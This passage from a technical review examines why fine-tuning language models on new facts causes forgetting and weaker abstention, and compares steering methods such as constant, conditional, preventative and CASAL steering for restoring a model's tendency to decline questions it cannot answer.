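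Neither remedy would obviously help a model decline to answer. A model that cannot store the new facts is still trained to answer questions about them, and its attention layers might learn to do so. With self-distillation, a chat model would keep its teacher's tendency to decline only if the teacher still had that tendency after an epoch of training to answer every question. These are inferences, because the experiments measured accuracy on known facts, not how often the models declined.

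Both remedies also helped when the researchers trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. Compared with the highest accuracy on old facts reached in any run, final accuracy was 7.4 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points lower with self-distillation, and 0.9 points lower with attention-only training. The ordinary run reached that highest accuracy midway through training and finished only 2.6 points below where it began. That is about six of the 229 test questions, so the practical harm may be small.

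### Less attention to the name

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* locates the problem in a different part of the model. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They used further pretraining to teach base models the facts for 2,000 of these people. They then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning questions and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the models until fine-tuning.

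The main model was again Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the researchers replaced the known people with unknown ones in questions about a single attribute, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. For birth years it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, and for universities from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by at most about 3 points. Accuracy on a set of real questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on which attribute's questions they had changed.

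A few unknown facts did far more damage when the training data contained no known facts about the same attribute. This looks more like a learned response to a type of question than like interference between names. If every training question about birth years is about someone the model doesn't know, the name helps little in predicting the answer, and the model can reduce its loss by learning which years are common.

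The researchers also tested how wording affects the spread of the damage. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested variants about known people. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants that shared most of their words with the training question, even if the meaning had changed, for example from an odd birth year to an even one. It fell by 6 or 7 points on variants with different wording, even if the meaning was the same.

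To look for a mechanism, they measured attention to the person's name at the position where the model produces the first token of the fact. Both this attention and accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts in training rose. They then added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original value during fine-tuning. This restored much of the lost accuracy, both on the affected attribute and on the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to the names fell even further, so preserving that attention cannot be the whole reason the penalty helped.

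The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, adds known facts at the end of training. In the hardest test, known facts made up the last 20% of the data and all the earlier examples were unknown. Accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real questions slightly exceeded it. Attention to names also recovered. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well, and even putting known facts in only the last 5% was clearly better than random order.

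The patch did not include the people in the test, so it could not have retaught the model facts about them. It also helped with an attribute for which it contained no known examples. Much of the loss must therefore have come from the model failing to retrieve facts it still stored. This does not rule out interference, because Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may damage retrieval without erasing the fact.

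Forgetting does not require lower attention, however. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while their small models lost old facts during fine-tuning. They reproduced the loss in a network with one hidden layer and no attention, which had learned 8,192 pairs of random vectors and answers. This supports interference in the feed-forward layers, but it also somewhat weakens the case against limited capacity as a cause. The network had just 256 hidden neurons, and learning new vectors disturbed old answers even though random vectors overlap only slightly.

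### The attention objection

The fall in attention is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning raises the known-entity signal, because steering along the known-entity direction raised attention to names in experiments by Ferrando and colleagues. The known-entity hypothesis could still hold if fine-tuning instead weakened the default of declining, or strengthened the signal's inhibition of that default, since neither change would give a reason to expect attention to rise or fall.

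The objection is limited even against a raised signal, because the researchers measured attention on questions about people the models knew, while the hypothesis concerns names that a model recognises without knowing the answer. Fine-tuning might raise the signal for these half-familiar names but not for well-known ones, where it was already high.

The reported changes in attention also depend on the comparison model, which was fine-tuned on known facts. That training itself increases attention to names. When the researchers trained on known facts while holding the attention layers near their original outputs, attention to names ended 9% lower than with normal training. Part of the reported fall may therefore come from this increase in the comparison model.

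The evidence linking the signal to attention also comes from very large pushes to the signal. Che and Li found that the known-entity latent had almost no effect on recall at ordinary levels, though they did not measure attention. A modest rise in the signal might barely change attention, and fine-tuning might lower attention in some other way.

The use of base models is a smaller problem than it may seem, because they already have entity latents in which a general rise in the signal could have shown up. But they lack the connection from recognition to declining, and fine-tuning a chat model might change that connection first. On balance, the result makes a general rise in the signal less likely, but it is weak evidence about a rise confined to unfamiliar names.

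### What interference leaves unexplained

Suppose a chat model answers 95 of 100 known questions correctly and declines 90 of 100 questions that it cannot answer. After fine-tuning on identifiers, it still answers 95 known questions correctly but no longer declines any of the questions it cannot answer. The test that Kaplan and colleagues used would show no damage. Their results are therefore strong evidence against habit as the main cause of forgetting, but they do not rule out that the model acquired a habit of answering.

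Random identifiers may also not trigger name recognition. A model could treat Loc_fcfb46ee as a code from a database and learn to answer questions about such codes without changing how it responds to names. This too is an inference, because nobody has measured the known-entity signal on these identifiers.

Interference between facts alone can't easily explain why Llama3-8B-Instruct declined to answer far less often after fine-tuning. The companies in its training data had names such as Wnzatj SAS, which look more like random identifiers than familiar names. After training, the model invented answers to questions about other made-up things. It had never stored answers to those questions that it could forget, so training must have changed its tendency to decline.

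Interference could still have caused that change, if it affected more than stored facts. In the memory account, "decline" can be a possible answer with its own vector. A new fact about Bergadena would then lower the score for declining on other unfamiliar towns, in proportion to their overlap with Bergadena. The same training could also raise the known-entity signal for similar names, as in the toy model of declining. So one round of fine-tuning could make the model both place Milan in Greece and make up an answer when asked which country an obscure village is in.

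An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by fine-tuning copies of a chat model that reliably declines questions about unfamiliar places. One copy would learn facts about identifiers, and another would learn the same number of facts about city-like names. The table shows the results expected under each mechanism, assuming that identifiers do not engage name recognition.

| Mechanism | Accuracy on known cities, after identifiers | Accuracy on known cities, after city-like names | Declining about other unfamiliar towns, after identifiers | Declining about other unfamiliar towns, after city-like names |
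|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference between stored facts | Almost unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| General habit of answering | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Raised known-entity signal | Unchanged | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | Falls |
| Interference and a raised signal together | Almost unchanged | Falls | Almost unchanged | Falls |

Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the vectors for known places moved at the last token of the name in a middle layer, which is also where researchers read the entity latents. They measured only the total movement, some of which may have been along the known-entity direction. Measuring movement along that direction, for both known and unfamiliar names, would show whether interference affects the known-entity signal.

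## Repairing abstention by steering

Steering can make a chat model decline more often, so developers might use it to repair a model that fine-tuning has made too ready to answer. Constant steering pushes the model towards declining on every question, while conditional steering does so only on questions that a detector marks as unanswerable. Preventative steering is applied during fine-tuning and aims to reduce the training pressure that weakens abstention.

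Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tried constant and preventative steering on a chat model fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts. Both methods brought the model's tendency to make things up back to its original level, but with constant steering the model could no longer state most of the facts it had just learned. Chen and Arditi steered with a general "hallucination" direction, not a known-entity direction, and did not measure abstention separately. Conditional steering appears to be untested on such a model.

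### Pushing every question towards declining

The direction for a constant push usually comes from comparing two sets of questions. If m₁ is the model's average activation on questions it should decline and m₀ its average on questions it should answer, the direction is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed such a direction for Qwen3-4B in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, using 64 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differed only in a name. For example, one pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. They recorded activations at the last token, then added the direction at one layer at a time with strengths from 2 to 32.

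Steering at a strength of 16 changed the model's behaviour most without garbling many replies. At some middle layers, it made the model decline more questions about invented entities, but also more about real ones. Random vectors had no effect. Directions computed from unmatched sets of questions worked less well, probably because they also reflected differences in topic and wording.

Itai and colleagues computed two more directions, one for ambiguous questions and one for harmful requests. Steering along any of the three changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons, so steering meant to restore abstention could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Their unanswerable factual questions were all about invented entities, so the results do not show whether steering would help with an obscure question about a famous person.

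A direction based on the model's confidence might suit those questions better, because confidence can depend on the attribute as well as the name. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B could choose an answer or abstain. The researchers compared two sets of cases: those in which the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and those in which it was not. Steering along the difference between the two sets moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. However, choosing a listed option to abstain is easier than declining unprompted in a chat.

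Galeone and colleagues combined a direction that detects invented entities with one that promotes declining:

d(θ) = d_detect · cos θ + d_decline · sin θ

Here d_decline is the part of the declining direction perpendicular to d_detect. At θ = 15°, the mixture is 0.97 d_detect + 0.26 d_decline. Steering Gemma 2 2B with this mixture at a strength of 15 raised the share of questions about obviously invented entities that it declined from 40% to 73%. For more plausible inventions, such as a question about who signed the Treaty of Valmora, the share rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things.

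The choice of 15° has little support. In the test used to choose it, the model declined to answer for 16 to 18 of the 20 invented entities at every angle, a difference of at most two replies. The larger test did not compare angles, but it shows that a constant push can sometimes restore a good deal of declining with few side effects, at least in a model that still distinguishes real entities from invented ones.

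### What a constant push can restore

The toy model of declining shows when steering should work. Its score for declining is A = b − w·k, where b is the default, k is the known-entity signal and w is how strongly the signal inhibits declining. Suppose steering adds the same amount to A for every question. If fine-tuning has lowered b from 4 to 2.5, adding 1.5 restores every score exactly. Adding 1.5 also cancels a bypass with a strength of 1.5.

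A raised signal is harder to repair. The original scores are −2 for a known entity and 1 for a merely familiar one, a gap of 3. If the signal for the familiar entity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its score falls to 4 − 6 × 0.8 = −0.8, and the gap shrinks to 1.2. A constant push moves both scores equally, so it can't widen the gap. The table shows the smallest push that restores the original 73% rate of declining for merely familiar entities. In the last row, the signal for strangers has also risen by 0.3, as in the earlier example.

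| Fault | Push added to A | Known entity, before and after the push | Merely familiar entity, before and after | Stranger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker default (b = 2.5) | 1.5 | 3% → 12% | 38% → 73% | 87% → 97% |
| Stronger inhibition (w = 9) | 1.5 | 1% → 3% | 38% → 73% | 96% → 99% |
| Raised signal for unknown entities | 1.8 | 12% → 45% | 31% → 73% | 83% → 97% |

With the raised signal, the repaired model declines almost half the questions it can answer. Weaker steering is only a compromise. At a strength of 0.9, the model would decline 25% of questions about known entities and 52% of those about merely familiar ones.

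Stronger inhibition, the fault that best matches the wording of the hypothesis, is easy to repair in this model. It widens the gap between known and merely familiar entities, so constant steering restores abstention while the language model still declines fewer questions about known entities than it did originally. Whether constant steering can work therefore depends on which fault fine-tuning causes, which nobody has yet measured.

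### Pushing only when the model seems not to know

In principle, using a detector to decide when to steer could keep the model from declining more questions about known entities. With the raised signal, the readings are 1.0 for a known entity, 0.8 for a merely familiar one and 0.4 for an unfamiliar one. If steering adds 1.8 only when the reading is below 0.9, all three rates of declining return to their original values. The threshold has to be higher than before fine-tuning, when 0.75 was halfway between the known and merely familiar readings. A detector that still used 0.75 would miss the merely familiar entity, which most needs the repair.

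Real detectors make mistakes even with a good threshold. If this one wrongly triggered steering on 10% of known questions and missed 20% of those about merely familiar entities, the model would decline about 15% of the known questions and 65% of the others, instead of 12% and 73%.

*Dr. No* (2026) describes a gradual version for models that take both images and text. The detector averages the activity of a few sparse-autoencoder features associated with abstention:

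u(x) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

A further function turns u(x) into a gate, g(x), and the steering update becomes

x ← x + α · g(x) · d

When the abstention features are barely active, the gate stays almost closed and applies little or no steering. Developers can also set a minimum for the gate, so that every question gets a little steering. The researchers designed the gate because steering all questions equally can make a model refuse too often. The method assumes that the abstention features still respond to the right questions. If fine-tuning has suppressed them, the gate will stay closed on the questions that need steering.

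Galeone and colleagues tried to build a gate in Gemma 2 2B that would adjust attention in later layers according to one feed-forward layer's output along the detection direction. None of the nine versions they tried changed the model's behaviour. The difference between real and invented entities was only about 0.01 in one layer's output, but it added up to about 50 across all the layers. A gate might work better if it read the residual stream, which contains that running total.

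Steering methods can also compute a different direction for each question. In *FineSteer* (2026), these methods reduced hallucination significantly more than methods that used the same direction for every question. Their advantage was smaller for blocking attempts to trick a model into harmful replies, perhaps because factual questions need more varied corrections.

### Training a conditional push into the weights

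Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained a model to produce the effect of conditional steering without a detector or a push at run time. They sampled ten answers to each question. At least seven correct answers made the question known, and at least seven wrong ones made it unknown. They then computed the average activation for each group at the last token of the question, in one chosen layer:

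v = average for unknown questions − average for known questions

The target activation is the original plus αv for an unknown question and the original minus αv for a known one. Training adjusts part of that layer to minimise the squared distance between its output and the target. After training, the layer itself must determine which way to shift the activation for a new question.

These labels apply to whole questions, so an obscure question about a famous person can count as unknown. This is an advantage over a direction that separates known from unknown names. The table gives results on questions that the researchers did not use for training.

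| Test | Model | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA | CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA | Original | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| PopQA | CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

Steering greatly reduces wrong answers on PopQA, but it also reduces correct answers to known questions by more than first appears. Some of the rates for known questions add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures presumably cover only the questions the model answered. If so, the share of all known questions answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80% on TriviaQA and from about 75% to 68% on PopQA.

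Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about the entities that Ferrando and colleagues collected. They report that wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But two of the three baseline figures for this test are the same as those for TriviaQA, and the baseline accuracy is inconsistent with another figure in the paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

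CASAL and constant steering reduced wrong answers to unknown questions by similar amounts, but constant steering also lowered accuracy on questions the model had been able to answer. The toy model predicts this result when known and unknown questions have similar scores.

CASAL needs as few as 640 training questions, so developers could plausibly run it after each round of fine-tuning, using new labels and directions from the fine-tuned model. The main experiments do not test CASAL on a model that has first learned unfamiliar facts, so they do not show whether it would preserve those facts.

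### Steering while the model learns new facts

In preventative steering, developers add a direction during fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to invent answers. The weights then need to change less to fit the training examples. When developers remove the direction after fine-tuning, the model's behaviour should be closer to the original.

In the toy model, training lowers the default, b, in proportion to the probability of declining. For a question about a stranger, the score is 3.4 and that probability is 97%, so training on an unfamiliar example lowers b sharply. Adding a push of 8 towards answering during training reduces the score to −4.6 and the probability to 1%, so training barely lowers b. With a push of only 4, training would still have to lower the score by 4 to reach −4.6, and the model would then decline 35% of questions about strangers once the push was removed. If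 training reached the same score without any push, the model would decline 1% of them.

The hallucination direction comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a model instructions that encourage or discourage a trait, and another model judges whether each reply shows the trait and makes sense. They subtract the average activations for replies without the trait from those for replies with it, which gives one direction for each layer. A hallucination direction made this way reflects how a model behaves when it invents things for any reason, and may have little to do with recognising a name.

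Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, with 20 differently worded conversations per fact. They reasoned that a true but unfamiliar fact resembles an invented one to the model, so the model could learn either the facts themselves or a general tendency to state things it is unsure of. They steered at every layer and tried a range of strengths. The table shows the results at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

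| Model | Hallucination score, 0 to 100 | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 20 | About 6% | Original level |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Higher | 93% | – |
| Constant steering after fine-tuning, strength 2.0 | About 20 | 37% | Much lower |
| Preventative steering, strength 1.25 | About 20 | 79% | Largely preserved |

This is the most direct evidence on whether steering can repair the damage. Constant steering removed the inventions but also most of the new knowledge, so the two were evidently hard to separate along this direction. Preventative steering did much better, but it still reduced accuracy on the new facts by 14 points. The accuracy score doesn't show whether the model failed to learn some of those facts or learned them but declined to state them after the steering ended.

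The hallucination score is based on only 20 questions, with ten replies to each. Chen and Arditi did not separate unfamiliar people from familiar people with unknown attributes, and they report no comparison with random directions. A low score shows that the model invented less, but not whether it declined the right questions. In another experiment, they used preventative steering during fine-tuning on ordinary medical data, which did not by itself make the model hallucinate more. The hallucination score fell from its original level to about zero, so the method can change a model even when there is no damage to prevent.

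*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect on hallucination. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that encouraged hallucination and steered at one layer. At a strength of 1.25, which had been enough for Chen and Arditi, all three models still had hallucination scores above 96%. Even at 3, the scores were 77% for Qwen2.5-7B, 95% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70% for Qwen2.5-14B. Steering one layer instead of all of them may explain the difference. So may the training data, which taught the models to make things up instead of teaching them true facts.

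The same steering changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Between strengths of 0 and 3, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened these refusals in the first place, so the drop may not be a net improvement. The drop also shows that the direction is not specific to missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between strengths mean little.

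### Large pushes, old directions and other models

Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer even a question about a famous basketball player. This took large steering strengths (400 to 550, about twice the activation's norm), which Ferrando and colleagues chose using a validation set. Che and Li found that the latent hardly affected declining at ordinary levels.

A repair may not always need such a large push. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary "unknown" value along a different direction was enough to make the model decline most questions about known entities. A push of that size might restore abstention in a damaged Llama model, but in this experiment it also made the model decline many questions it could have answered.

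Fine-tuning may also make an old direction less useful. Shi and colleagues found that probes from an original model still worked after fine-tuning, which is encouraging for detectors, although their questions tested false premises. But the readings along a direction can change even if the direction itself doesn't. Galeone and colleagues found that real entities had higher readings than invented ones along their detection direction in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but lower readings in the chat version. A short round of fine-tuning on facts may change the readings less than full chat training does, but developers should at least check them again before reusing a threshold.

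Computing a new direction after fine-tuning would partly avoid this problem. If the model no longer declines any questions, researchers can't compare declined questions with answered ones, but they can still compare questions it gets right with questions it gets wrong. That gives them a direction for missing knowledge, but steering along it may not make the model decline.

Steering strengths do not transfer well between models. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 for Llama 3.2 1B, which they steered in the opposite direction to make it invent answers. Gemma 2 9B was resistant to the same steering. The right strength may also depend on the language. In the informal experiment that added Michael Jordan's features to a question about Michael Batkin, doubling the features still favoured "basketball" in English, but in Arabic it reduced the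 probability of the expected word to well below its original level. A developer would probably have to set the strength separately for each model, and perhaps for each language.

Steering also can't be expected to supply missing facts. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction corrected none of the invented answers in seven models, at any of six strengths. Six of the models were base models, and the test counted correct answers rather than how often the models declined, so it does not rule out using steering to repair abstention. *HACK* similarly found that steering reduced errors when a model had the relevant knowledge but not when it lacked it.

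### How to judge a repair

A steered model that declined every question would never make anything up, so a fair test needs to include at least four kinds of question and judge the steered model against the original model's behaviour.

| Questions | A successful repair | A failure this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts that were not in the training data | The model answers as accurately and as readily as before | The push makes it decline too much |
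| The facts taught in fine-tuning | The model still answers them | The repair removes what training added |
| Strangers | The model declines as often as before | The default is still too weak |
| Familiar entities with unknown attributes | The model declines as often as before | The repair only responds to unfamiliar names |

Researchers should test the fine-tuned model both with and without steering. Otherwise, they could blame steering for forgetting that happened during fine-tuning, the kind Kaplan and colleagues measured. They also need new labels for which facts the model retains, because it should now decline questions about facts it has forgotten.

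Estimating how often a model declines to answer requires many separate questions. If a model declines 73% of 20 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. With 200 questions it is about 6. Sampling ten replies to each of 20 questions is less precise than asking 200 questions, because replies to the same question tend to be alike. Researchers should also choose the steering direction, layer and strength on one set of questions and report results on another.

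Steering with random directions tests whether a repair depends on the specific direction or just on disturbing the model. The random directions should have the same length as the real one and be added at the same layers and tokens. If the real direction works no better than a random one, it still has a 1 in 11 chance of producing the largest effect when compared with ten random directions, and a 1 in 101 chance when compared with 100. The comparison should include how often the model declines known questions, because a random direction that makes it decline more of everything could otherwise look like a repair.
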